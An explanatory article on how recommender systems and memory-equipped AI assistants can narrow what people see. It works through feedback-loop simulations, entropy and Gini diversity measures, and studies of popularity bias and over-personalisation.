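# Filter bubbles, diversity collapse and profile-based substitution in recommender systems, and whether they carry over to conversational assistants

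## How recommenders and personalised assistants decide what to show

A recommender system is software that scores items for a user and shows the highest-scoring ones. Online shops use recommenders to pick products, streaming services to pick films and songs, and social networks to pick posts. The scores are based on records of what people clicked, bought, watched to the end or skipped in the past. A personalised assistant instead writes an answer to whatever the user types, using a large language model, which is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text. Many assistants now also have a memory, made up of facts, summaries or past conversations that the product saves between sessions and adds to the model's input.

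Recommenders and personalised assistants both choose what to show partly from a user profile, which is whatever the system stores or infers about a person, as numbers, attributes or text. Profiles save people time, since someone who has bought ten detective novels probably wants an eleventh more than a book on tax law. But a profile can also narrow what one person sees, push many people towards the same few things, or outweigh what the person wants today. Researchers have studied these failures in recommenders for years. Assistants with memory are much newer (ChatGPT's dates from April 2024), and whether the same failures occur there depends on how the two kinds of system work.

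### Inside a recommender

A recommender starts from a log, such as a video service's record of everything its customers have watched. The log is in effect a very large table with a row for each user and a column for each video. Nearly all the cells are blank because nobody has watched more than a small fraction of the catalogue, and the recommender has to guess what belongs in them.

A common method gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, known as a vector or an embedding. Write θ_u for the vector of user u and β_i for the vector of item i. The score is then

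s = θ_u · β_i

where the dot means: multiply the two first numbers together, do the same with the second numbers and so on, and add up the results. Training begins with arbitrary numbers and nudges them, over many passes through the log, until the score comes out high for videos the user watched and low for videos the user passed over. People with similar histories end up with similar vectors, so the service fills one person's blanks partly from what similar people watched.

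Real systems use dozens or hundreds of numbers per vector, and nobody assigns each number a meaning. This example uses only two, to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first happens to track comedy and the second documentary, and a user, Ana, has the vector (0.9, 0.2).

| Video | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-up show | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Romantic comedy | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.69 |
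| Satirical documentary | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.59 |
| Nature documentary | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.27 |

The service shows a top-k list, the k items with the highest scores. If the screen has room for two, Ana gets the stand-up show and the romantic comedy. Her vector also includes a weaker preference for documentaries, but she sees none because they fall below the cut-off.

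After Ana watches the stand-up show, the service logs it, and the next round of training adjusts her vector. One simple rule moves the vector towards the watched item in proportion to how far the score fell short of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the move is 0.5 × (1 − 0.74) × (0.8, 0.1), which takes her vector to about (1.00, 0.21). The stand-up show now scores 0.82 and the nature documentary 0.29, so the gap has grown from 0.47 to 0.53. The log has no record of whether Ana would have liked the nature documentary, because she never had the chance to click on it.

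Large platforms run far more elaborate models than this one, but companies still build the profiles for prediction, and the people described can't read them. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) centres its argument on this property. Buttons such as "less of this" change a profile only indirectly. Ana wouldn't know what her 0.2 meant, and she can't open a settings page and change it to 0.6.

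### Inside an assistant with memory

An assistant has no catalogue and no top-k list. What happens is roughly this:

1. The user types a request.
2. The product fetches a stored profile, usually a written summary or a set of notes.
3. It may also search past conversations, files or email for passages that bear on the request. This step is retrieval.
4. All of this text goes into the model's input, next to the request and the company's own standing instructions.
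5. The model generates an answer from everything in the input.

The same model can serve every user, with personalisation coming from the text that accompanies the request. When a user asks about flights, the model determines how much a remembered detail, such as their love of coffee, affects the answer as it generates it, without an explicit formula.

*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini assistant chooses what to include in the model's limited input. Gemini 3, the model at the time, could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but a user's emails and photos alone often exceed that many times over. Google therefore uses "context packing", in which the system selects and condenses the pieces that seem relevant. This is in effect a small recommender inside the assistant, which chooses material for the model instead of the user. If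 a user asks for a list of restaurants near the hotel on a coming trip, the system looks for the hotel booking and the flight's arrival time, as well as past restaurant reservations as a guide to the user's taste.

The companies differ in what they store. OpenAI began with saved memories, a list of notes that ChatGPT wrote mostly when given a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming* that these notes went stale. Since April 2025, a background process has compiled a memory from past chats, and the version released in June 2026 also revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. Anthropic's Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended. It now adds short notes, filed by topic, during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. By default, Claude stores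 nothing on health, religion, politics and similar subjects.

Google relies more on existing records. According to its help pages, Gemini can use Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, saved data from Search and Maps, and YouTube history, but only if the user turns these connections on. YouTube's recommender helped produce that history, so some of what Gemini uses as evidence of a person's interests reflects what YouTube showed them. Users can also write standing instructions, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

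Assistants don't use stored information in every answer. ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve the response, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Gemini separates general questions from personal ones and answers the general ones faster. Claude keeps its topic notes separate from its search of old conversations, which paying users can start by asking what they discussed before. An assistant can therefore use stored information when it doesn't help, or leave it out when it would.

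Users can see and change a good deal of this, which is the clearest difference from Ana's vector:

- In ChatGPT they can correct a written summary of what it remembers, or select "Don't mention this again", which makes references to a fact rarer without deleting its source. The summary is a high-level view and may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.
- In Claude they can read, edit or delete each topic, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains.
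- Gemini gained a similar summary in November 2026, officially for adults in the US on a paid plan, though Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported that it also worked on a free account abroad.

Permanently deleting a remembered fact takes more work than editing it. In ChatGPT and Claude, a memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted, so the user has to delete both. In Gemini, the user has to delete the chats that mention the fact and disconnect the app that holds it, because doing only one leaves a copy that Gemini can still access. All three products also offer chats without memory. Users can move a written profile to another assistant. Google's *Make the switch* invites users to bring memories and whole chat histories from rival assistants, and Anthropic has an import tool.

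OpenAI published two ChatGPT replies to the same request, one with memory of the user and one without. The user wants a plan for a few free days in Singapore after a work trip in July. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the Marina Bay waterfront, then Chinatown, Little India and the murals of Kampong Glam, then a choice of gardens, beach or food markets. When it remembers that the user likes wildlife photography and quiet dinners and needs strong air conditioning, it builds the trip around gardens, a bird park and a night safari. It advises against the beach resorts and ranks the food halls low because the user dislikes cramped seating. OpenAI chose the example to show memory working well, and the second plan is probably better for this user, though it covers less of Singapore.

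The company says a good memory should carry useful context forward, follow preferences, and stay current. None of these aims covers leaving out a true, current fact when the request doesn't call for it.

### Measuring variety

Whether a system reduces diversity depends on which kind is measured. Individual diversity is how varied the items or answers are that one person receives or consumes. Collective diversity is how varied they are across all users. If a hundred people each read about only one subject, and no two read about the same one, individual diversity is as low as it can be while collective diversity is high. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, a review of 144 articles, but call collective diversity "systemic".

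Two measures come up again and again. The first is Shannon entropy. Take the share p of a person's viewing that falls in each category, and compute

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Higher entropy means higher diversity. If someone watches four comedies, two news reports, one football match and one concert, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. Eight comedies would give 0 bits, and two videos from each category would give 2, the maximum for four categories. Relabelling the four comedies as two sitcoms and two stand-up shows would raise the entropy of the same eight videos from 1.75 to 2.25 bits, so entropies from studies with different category schemes aren't comparable.

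The second measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For recommenders, it measures how unequally attention is spread across items. It is the average gap between the click counts of two items, over all possible pairs (counting each pair in both orders and each item paired with itself), divided by twice the average count. Four songs with 1, 1, 2 and 6 plays have an average gap of 2 and an average count of 2.5, so the Gini coefficient is 2 / 5 = 0.4. If all four had equal plays, it would be 0. If one song had all ten plays, it would be 0.75, and if one item had all the plays in a large catalogue, it would be close to 1.

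Unlike entropy, the Gini coefficient rises as diversity falls. It also depends on which items are counted. Adding four songs that nobody played to the example raises the coefficient from 0.4 to 0.7, even though listening hasn't changed. A study that leaves out unplayed items will therefore report more even consumption than one that includes the whole catalogue. Both measures can be applied to one person's history or to everyone's combined, so the statement "entropy fell" is ambiguous unless it specifies which.

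### Three ways it can go wrong

A **filter bubble** forms when personalisation narrows what one person sees. The term comes from the activist Eli Pariser, whose book *The Filter Bubble* appeared in 2011. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, describes personalised filters as "prediction engines" that together create a separate universe of information for each user. Pariser thought these bubbles were new in three ways. Each person is alone in their bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. People can't see the bubble, because Google doesn't tell them what it has inferred about them. And they don't choose to enter it, whereas they do choose to watch a partisan news channel.

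In *The Filter Bubble*, a 2011 interview with The Marginalian, Pariser said the harm is that what people are likely to click on isn't the same as what they need to know. Pariser also called Netflix's method conservative. A recommender that ranks films by predicted rating will choose a film certain to get four stars over one equally likely to get five or one, because the second film averages only three.

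The idea of the filter bubble began with a small test in which Pariser and a friend ran the same search and got almost entirely different results. That is good evidence of personalisation, but not of narrowing, because each person's results could still be varied. Researchers still dispute what counts as a bubble. People also confuse the term with "echo chamber". Pappalardo and colleagues use "filter bubble" when an individual receives content that fits their existing preferences or beliefs, and "echo chamber" when members of a group reinforce one another's opinions or choices. An echo chamber can form without any algorithm, for example in a club or a family.

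**Diversity collapse** is a large fall in variety, either individual or collective. The collective kind often involves popularity bias, where a system shows popular items more often than users' tastes warrant. If a thousand people ask for a novel and all get the same three titles, each person may discover something new, but the group as a whole is reading only three books. An assistant could have this effect even without memory, because one model answers everybody. Diversity collapse is different from "model collapse", in which an AI model degrades over time.

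**Profile-based substitution** happens when a system answers from what it has stored about the user instead of what the user asks for now. Venkatachary lists examples among Gemini's known problems, under the name "tunnel vision". A person who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary of coffee shops. Another, who has a marathon coming up, asks what socks to buy and is told only about running socks. "Profile-based substitution" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Research papers mostly use the terms "over-personalisation" or "irrational personalisation". Over-personalisation is the broader idea, covering any use of personal information that makes a response worse for the request at hand, including a pointless mention of the user's job.

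Other errors on Google's list look similar but come from a false or outdated profile. Gemini may suggest heavy metal concerts to someone who bought tickets as a present for a brother, or an anniversary dinner to someone who has since divorced. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, adds the example of a parent who doesn't care for golf but has hundreds of photos from a golf course, having gone there for a son. Users can correct these errors, although Google admits that Gemini sometimes misses corrections. The traveller to Australia has no false fact to correct, because that person does like coffee shops, and deleting the preference would make Gemini's next breakfast suggestion worse.

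## How a recommender narrows when it learns from its own output

People can only click on what a service shows them, so a log of clicks reflects both what users like and what the recommender showed them. If a music service plays one song a thousand times and another ten times, the first will almost certainly get more likes, even if listeners prefer the second. People are also more likely to click on an item when it is near the top of a list.

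A service that trains on such a log treats its own past decisions as evidence about its users. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape users' behaviour and that behaviour becomes its next training data. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) use the term algorithmic confounding for the problem that occurs when a platform models what users do without accounting for the recommendations that influenced them.

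### A feed that copies its own clicks

Suppose a feed shows a user 100 posts per round from two genres, A and B. The user clicks on 60% of the A posts and 40% of the B posts, and these rates never change. The first feed is half A and half B. In each later feed, A's share of the posts equals its share of the clicks in the previous round.

| Round | A posts | B posts | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | A's share of clicks |
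|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| 3 | 69.2 | 30.8 | 41.5 | 12.3 | 77% |
| 4 | 77.1 | 22.9 | 46.3 | 9.1 | 84% |
| 5 | 83.5 | 16.5 | 50.1 | 6.6 | 88% |

Copying the 60/40 split into the feed once would be reasonable. But A then gets more clicks both because the user prefers it and because the feed shows more of it, and the recommender treats all those clicks as preference. Each round multiplies the ratio of A to B by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so after ten rounds A has 98% of the clicks. With a much weaker preference, 51% against 49%, A reaches the same share in about a hundred rounds.

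Dividing clicks by exposures corrects the drift. In round 5 the user clicked on 50.1 of 83.5 A posts and 6.6 of 16.5 B posts, which again gives click rates of 0.6 and 0.4. A feed that sets its shares in proportion to these rates stays at 60/40, and one that has already drifted returns to that split in one step.

This works only if the company records what it displayed as well as what people clicked, and keeps displaying some of everything. If the feed contains only two B posts, there is a 36% chance that the user clicks on neither, which would make the estimated liking for B zero. If it contains none, the estimate would require dividing by zero.

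A recommender with an accurate estimate of the user's taste may still not produce a varied feed. A feed of 60% A and 40% B gets 52 clicks per hundred posts, while a feed of only A gets 60, so a service that maximizes clicks will drop B. Exposure correction fixes the error in the profile, but the service must separately choose how to turn that profile into a feed.

### A simulated community with fixed tastes

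Chaney and colleagues built a community of 100 simulated users to see what the loop does when many people share one recommender. Every item has a fixed utility for every user, meaning how much that user would get out of it. The utility V has two parts:

V = P + Q

P is the part of an item's utility that the user knows in advance, for example from a description, and Q is the part the user learns only by trying the item. The platform can't observe either. Without Q, users would already know everything and recommendations would be pointless, but in these simulations users know, on average, 98% of the utility beforehand.

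In each round, every user picks one item they haven't picked before, the one with the highest value of

rank^(−0.8) × P

where rank is the item's place in the recommended list. The first place counts in full, the second for 0.57 and the tenth for 0.16. An item in tenth place must therefore promise over six times as much as the top item to win. Ten new items arrive each round, and the simulation mixes them into the lists at random.

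The researchers compared six algorithms:

- Popularity ranks items by how many users have picked them, so everyone gets the same ranking.
- Content filtering matches the attributes of items to a profile of the user.
- Matrix factorisation learns a vector for each user and item from past choices, as in Ana's example.
- Social filtering uses the choices of people the user is connected to.
- Random puts the items in random order.
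- Ideal ranks items by their true utility, which no real platform could do.

Each algorithm ran in two ways. With single training, it learned once, from 50 rounds of choices among randomly recommended new items, and then made recommendations for another 50 rounds. With repeated training, it learned after ten such random rounds and again in each of the remaining 90, using all the data so far. Only the repeatedly trained algorithm kept learning from behaviour it had influenced.

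Chaney and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how alike users became. The index is the number of items both users picked divided by the number that either picked. Two people with ten items each, five in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. They paired each user with the one the algorithm rated most similar, then subtracted the score the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes ought to overlap somewhat.

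After single training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated training, every algorithm except random pushed it above the ideal, and the excess grew over the rounds without a matching gain in utility. Pairing users at random tested whether the whole community was converging. The overlap between these pairs also increased, which is a fall in collective diversity in the terms used here. Popularity increased it most, followed by matrix factorisation and social filtering, and content filtering increased it least.

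The losses were uneven, and users who got less utility than ideal recommendations would have given them generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes may lose the most, because a short vector describes them poorly. But the link between overlap and lost utility is a correlation, and an algorithm that misjudges someone could cause both.

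They also tried weighting the data to correct for confounding, and found that it could raise utility and reduce overlap at the same time. They call this test preliminary and give no figures for it.

Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description using their own open-source software, and ran 400 trials per algorithm instead of the original ten. They reproduced the main pattern, in which repeated training made users much more alike than single training did. But the description left some details open, such as whether a new item could appear at random more than once, so the team ruled out many possible versions before choosing the one that came closest to the original results. This makes the agreement weaker evidence than a match at the first attempt would have been.

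An early version of the same Princeton group's simulation gave a different result. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) explains that this version paired users by their true tastes instead of the algorithm's estimate of them. The two versions differed in only one line of code among hundreds, but in the early one, matrix factorisation and content filtering made users *less* alike than ideal recommendations did.

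Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, and it makes sense that they give opposite results. An algorithm recommends similar items to users it considers similar, so pairing users by its estimates selects those most likely to overlap. Ideal recommendations direct users with the same true tastes to the same items, while a less accurate algorithm spreads them across different items. The finding for randomly paired users doesn't depend on this choice, so it is stronger evidence that collective diversity fell.

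Lucherini and colleagues then added creators who each made more of whatever users had just picked from their work. The average creator's output narrowed under every algorithm, including random, and it narrowed most under popularity and social filtering. A feedback loop can therefore narrow the range of items available to recommend, as well as the range people see.

### When tastes move too

In Chaney's model, users' preferences never change. Real people may come to like something because they keep seeing it, and in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) worked out when this would push interests to extremes. They write μ for a user's interest in an item, positive for liking and negative for dislike. Interest is weakly degenerate if there is no limit to how far it gets from its starting point, even if it keeps coming back. It is strongly degenerate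 if it moves away without limit and doesn't return.

Their two main theorems concern an item that the service goes on showing forever:

- **Weak degeneracy** follows if there is some threshold above which interest always has a chance of rising at the next showing, and below which it always has a chance of falling. There is also a technical condition on continuity.
- **Strong degeneracy** follows if, in addition, no single showing can move interest by more than a fixed amount, and very high interest rises on average while very low interest falls on average, in both cases by at least some fixed amount.

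The weak condition is very easy to meet. An interest that went up or down by one on a coin toss would satisfy it, with no reinforcement at all. The strong condition assumes that people's strong likes and dislikes reinforce themselves. The theorem shows what follows if exposure works that way, but whether it does can't be settled mathematically.

Jiang and colleagues also give cases in which interest stays bounded. Suppose each showing changes interest according to

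next μ = (1 + k) × μ + b

If k is 0.1 and b is 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and keeps growing exponentially. If k is −0.1, it shrinks to 0.35 and approaches zero. More generally, interest settles at −b/k whenever k lies between −2 and 0. A listener who tires of a song a little each time it plays has a k in this range, so no recommender could make that listener's interest grow without limit.

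When a user's interests reinforce themselves, the recommender affects how fast this happens. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who sees five items at a time from a catalogue of 100, for 5,000 rounds. They compared random selection, two standard methods that learn by trial and error (Thompson sampling and UCB), and two "oracles" with exact information about the user. One oracle showed the items the user currently liked best, and the other showed those whose appeal changed fastest with exposure. The second oracle drove interests to extremes fastest, followed by the first, then the two learning methods, with random selection far behind. Under every method except random selection, the user's strongest interests and the items shown soon narrowed to the same five.

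In this model, a more accurate profile speeds up the narrowing. A little random noise made the first oracle narrow faster, because it occasionally turned up an item that reinforced itself even more strongly. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the narrowing.

The sure way to prevent degeneration is to limit how many times each item is shown, which requires a steady supply of new items. When the catalogue grew at a constant rate, interests stopped degenerating under both learning methods. UCB, which always tries unseen items first, mostly prevented degeneration even with slower growth. Interests still degenerated under the oracles, because nothing led them to explore beyond the existing favourites.

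*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) objects that this theory leaves out how recommenders choose items. The theory assumes that the service shows each item endlessly and that items are unrelated, so that liking one cooking video reveals nothing about the next. The paper instead analyses matrix factorisation, with a user whose tastes drift towards items that suit them. The true probability that the user likes an item is slightly higher than predicted when the system predicts they will probably like it, and slightly lower when it predicts dislike.

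When this drift is moderately strong and the system predicts a 62% chance that a user will like an item, the true chance is about 79%. The user likes more items than predicted, so the system raises its estimate, but by then the true chance has risen again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the user's vector gets longer in every round and never settles, as long as it doesn't start at exactly zero and the items vary in every dimension the vectors describe.

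The proof avoids the two simplifications, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the user always stays ahead of the prediction. Without drift, the expected change in the vector is zero.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook users whose video feeds had contained a lot of borderline nudity, with about 37,000 people in each of two groups. For one group, the company cut the scores of such videos to a tenth of their original value. That group saw fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The result is useful evidence about a remedy, but it doesn't show that earlier recommendations had created the taste, because the researchers measured exposure and interaction and had no separate measure of what people wanted.

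### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

The models described so far use invented users and items, except for some runs by Kalimeris and colleagues on film and song ratings. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real records of Amazon purchases by 1,021 people across 1,448 product categories, and of listening by 366 Last.fm users across 9,254 artists. They trained and tested eight recommenders on the first six months of each dataset, then simulated the next 24 months. Simulated users were active on the same days as the real ones and picked the same number of items.

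The central setting is the adoption rate, η, which is the probability that a user makes a given pick from a list of 20 recommendations rather than choosing alone. The researchers tried η = 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They retrained the recommender at the end of every month. During the first year they used all the data so far, and after that mostly the latest twelve months. They ran each combination five times.

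At the end of the 24 months, individual diversity was generally higher in runs with a high adoption rate (η). The difference was large on Last.fm and small on Amazon, where some recommenders slightly lowered diversity at moderate rates. But within each run, individual diversity fell from month to month, at every adoption rate and on both datasets. High adoption raised diversity at the start but left the downward trend much the same.

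*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, used only Amazon data and compared only the final results for individual diversity. It concluded that the feedback loop broadens what individuals buy. The 2026 paper calls that gain illusory and concludes that the loop narrows individual consumption over time.

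The runs at η = 0 test this conclusion. With no adoption, the recommender has no influence on what anyone picks, as the 2025 paper states. The 2026 paper reports that individual diversity falls "for all adoption rates", which includes zero, although it gives no separate figures for that case. Since diversity falls even without the recommender's influence, the recommender alone can't be the cause of the decline.

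The users' own choice rule is a likely cause of the fall in diversity when there is no recommender. When simulated users choose alone, 40% of their options are the items they have picked most often before, 40% are items popular with everyone, and 20% are random items that are new to them. Each purchase makes the same item more likely to be among next month's options, so habit creates a feedback loop of its own. At η = 1, every pick comes from the recommender's list, and diversity also falls. Either the habit loop or the recommender loop seems to be enough to reduce diversity in this simulation, so a decline on a real platform wouldn't show which one caused it.

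Part of the fall in diversity may also come from how it is measured. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate a Gini coefficient for each user over only the items in that user's history. If someone's drinks are always 70% coffee, 20% tea and 10% juice, the coefficient is 0 after one purchase, because there is only one item. After ten purchases, split seven, two and one, it is 0.4. This rise counts as a fall in diversity, although the person's taste hasn't changed. The six months of real data at the start reduce this effect but may not remove it.

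Comparing runs with and without the recommender at the same date is a better way to measure its effect. This comparison still shows a gain in individual diversity on Last.fm, where users who followed recommendations ended up spreading their listening more evenly than users who didn't. But with a recommender called SpectralCF, Last.fm users mostly divided their plays more evenly among artists they already knew, rather than exploring new ones.

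The same comparison shows a clearer effect on collective diversity. With SpectralCF on Amazon, the collective Gini coefficient at the end of the run was 0.71 at η = 0 and 0.95 at η = 1, where purchases had become concentrated on very few products. In a sample of products, coffee purchases rose 36% between η = 0.2 and η = 0.8, while purchases of electrical outlets fell 86%. The average overlap between users more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption under SpectralCF and two of the other recommenders.

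This didn't happen in every case. ItemKNN, a simpler method that recommends items similar to a user's earlier picks, moved some purchases towards niche products. On Last.fm, where a few hundred people choose among thousands of artists, the collective Gini changed little, and the overlap between users rose by at most 15%.

### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an outcome. Winecoff and colleagues compare this with a laboratory experiment and cite Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which leaves out almost everything about real housing but shows that a simple preference about neighbours is enough to divide a whole city. Simulations can also change one factor while keeping the others constant. Chaney's two training schedules used the same kinds of users, items and algorithms, which would be nearly impossible to arrange on a working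 platform. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) makes this case for simulation, but accepts that researchers still have to work out how to validate such models.

A simulation can't establish how strong the effect is in real life. The size of the simulated effect depends on numbers the researchers chose, such as the 98% of utility that Chaney's users know in advance, or the 40% of options that Barlacchi's users draw from their own history. Some of these choices have support in data. For instance, Chaney and colleagues based the effect of rank on observed click rates, and report that other versions of it gave the same results. But nobody has shown that real shoppers choose from Barlacchi's 40/40/20 mix.

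A remedy that works in simulation may not work with real users, according to *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), although simulating it first can catch problems before they reach users. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021) describes online controlled experiments as the gold standard for measuring effects on real users. These experiments are expensive, a company can run only a few at once, and the results may not last as users and catalogues change. They are also usually too short to follow a feedback loop through two years of retraining.

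Simulations of filter bubbles also disagree, partly because they measure different things. Winecoff and colleagues compared four of them. Chaney's measures overlap between users, while Jiang's measures changes within one user. A third, by Masoud Mansoury and colleagues, measures shifts both within users and between men and women. The fourth, by Guy Aridor and colleagues, mainly measures how similar each item is to the one the same user consumed just before. In that model, recommendations prevented a narrowing that would have happened without them. But when Aridor and colleagues measured overlap between users in the same model, they found that recommendations made users more alike.

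## Why one person's variety and everyone's variety can move in opposite directions

In Aridor and colleagues' model, recommendations reduce the narrowing of each user's choices but increase the overlap between users. Both can happen because the variety of a group's choices depends on how varied each member's choices are and on how much the members differ, and a recommender can increase one while reducing the other.

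### Eight shoppers and one hit

Suppose eight people each buy only their own niche item, say eight different obscure records. Each person's purchases have an entropy of 0 bits, because they all go to one item. The group's purchases divide evenly among eight items, which gives 3 bits. The shop then recommends the same hit record to everyone, and each person splits their purchases equally between the hit and their niche record. Individual entropy rises to 1 bit. Across the group, the hit has half of all purchases and each niche record has a sixteenth, so collective entropy is

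1/2 × 1 + 8 × 1/16 × 4 = 2.5 bits

Every person now has more variety than before, and the group has less.

As long as everyone buys the same number of items, the entropies follow a simple rule:

collective entropy = average individual entropy + D

D, or mutual information, measures how much people's purchases differ from one another. It is zero if everyone buys the same mix. Here, each person's variety rises by 1 bit, but D falls from 3 bits to 1.5, so the group's variety falls by half a bit.

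The result depends on how much of people's buying the hit takes over:

| Share of purchases going to the hit | Individual entropy | Collective entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3.00 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 1.56 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

When the hit takes 25% of purchases, both kinds of diversity are higher than at the start, because the group buys nine records instead of eight and none of them dominates. Collective entropy falls below 3 bits only when the hit takes more than about 29% of purchases. Beyond 50%, people buy the hit more often than their own records, and individual entropy falls too.

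A shop can also move its customers up the table by recommending each person their own kind of record instead of promoting the hit to everyone. Individual entropy can then fall from 1 bit to 0 while collective entropy rises from 2.5 bits to 3.

### Why recommenders favour popular items

Popularity bias often pushes people towards the same hit, largely because popular items have more data. Suppose a shop sells one record with 2,000 ratings that average 4.6 out of 5, and another with two ratings, both 5. Two ratings are weak evidence, so a common precaution is to add a few imaginary average ratings to every item. With ten imaginary ratings of 3.5, the popular record scores 4.59 and the obscure one 3.75. Both estimates are sensible, but the shop will now recommend the popular record to far more people, and the obscure one may never collect the ratings that would raise its score.

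Recommenders that count purchases have the same tendency. Suppose 200 people bought a tent. Sixty of them also bought a best-selling torch, and five bought a specialist stove that nobody else has bought. A panel headed "customers who bought this also bought" will put the torch first if it ranks items by the number of shared buyers, although the stove is much more closely connected to the tent. Dividing by each item's total sales would put the stove first, but it would also give a perfect score to any item whose only buyer also bought the tent.

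A popular item isn't always over-recommended, since many people may really like it.

### When past sales decide what to recommend

Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, a draft of a paper published in 2009, modelled how popularity bias builds up. A shop sells two products, white and black. Left alone, a customer chooses white with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, or tosses a coin if they are level, and the customer accepts the recommendation with probability r. The next customer therefore buys white with probability

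- p(1 − r) + r if white is ahead
- p(1 − r) if black is ahead

White's market share settles at one of these two values, which are 0.85 and 0.35 if p is 0.7 and r is 0.5. White ends up with 85% of sales about 73% of the time. Otherwise, chance early sales favor black, the shop keeps recommending it, and it holds 65% of the market permanently. Averaged over both outcomes, the distance from an even split grows from 0.20 to about 0.30.

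With a weaker preference and more persuasive recommendations (p = 0.55, r = 0.75), the less preferred product, black, can end up with 86% of sales. With a strong preference and weaker recommendations (p = 0.9, r = 0.25), black can't stay ahead because white would get over half of sales even while behind, so white's share always rises to 93%. Sales become more concentrated for most values of p and r, and the exceptions at the extremes come largely from how the model starts.

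All customers in this model have the same tastes, so it can't separate individual from collective diversity. So Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated 50 customers and 50 products as points on a map, where customers prefer products near them. Each customer initially knows about only some of the products. A recommendation permanently makes the customer aware of a product and temporarily makes it more appealing.

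They tested a basic recommender, which finds similar customers and suggests what those customers bought most. They also tested a version that divides each product's purchases by its total sales, to give obscure products a better chance. The averages over 1,000 runs were:

| | No recommendations | Basic recommender | With popularity discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of all sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
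| Products known per person | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products bought per person | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

With the popularity discount, the average customer bought a greater variety of products, yet total sales became more concentrated in 84% of runs. Customers discovered products that were new to them but that other people were already buying. Under the basic recommender, customers also learned of more products but bought fewer different ones, and collective diversity fell too.

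These results depend on how persuasive the recommendations are. When recommendations informed customers without persuading them, the basic recommender raised the Gini coefficient by just 1.4%, and the discounted version lowered it by the same amount. Very persuasive recommendations increased the shop's sales but left customers with products further from their tastes.

### A test on a retailer's website

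One of North America's five largest retailers ran an experiment on its Canadian website for two weeks in August 2013, with 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. Lee and Hosanagar analysed the data in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017 manuscript, published in 2019). Most visitors saw no recommendations. About a tenth saw a panel of other items that viewers of the same product had viewed, and another tenth saw other items that its buyers had bought.

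Purchases became more concentrated with both panels, and more so with the one based on purchases. Lee and Hosanagar measured how evenly sales were spread over subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers, using the Gini coefficient, which is higher when sales are more concentrated. The purchase panel raised it from 0.68 to 0.80 in home and pet products and from 0.71 to 0.81 in toys. The increase was significant in seven of the retailer's 16 main categories with the purchase panel and in four with the view panel, and neither panel significantly reduced concentration in any category. Across single products rather than subcategories, concentration rose significantly in every category.

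The study found no consistent change in individual diversity, but its measure could hardly have detected one. Only 16,774 visitors bought anything, and most of them bought one item. The individual Gini coefficient was calculated across the whole range on sale, so someone who buys from just one of about a thousand subcategories scores 0.999, and someone who buys equally from two scores 0.998. The group averages differed only in the fifth decimal place.

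Lee and Hosanagar also looked at which subcategories shared customers. On average, each of the top five subcategories shared customers with 36 others without recommendations and with 52 others with the purchase panel. The top five's share of all purchases rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. This fits the example of the eight shoppers, in which people explore more but converge on the same places. However, part of the rise from 36 to 52 may be simply because buyers who saw this panel bought 5% more items each.

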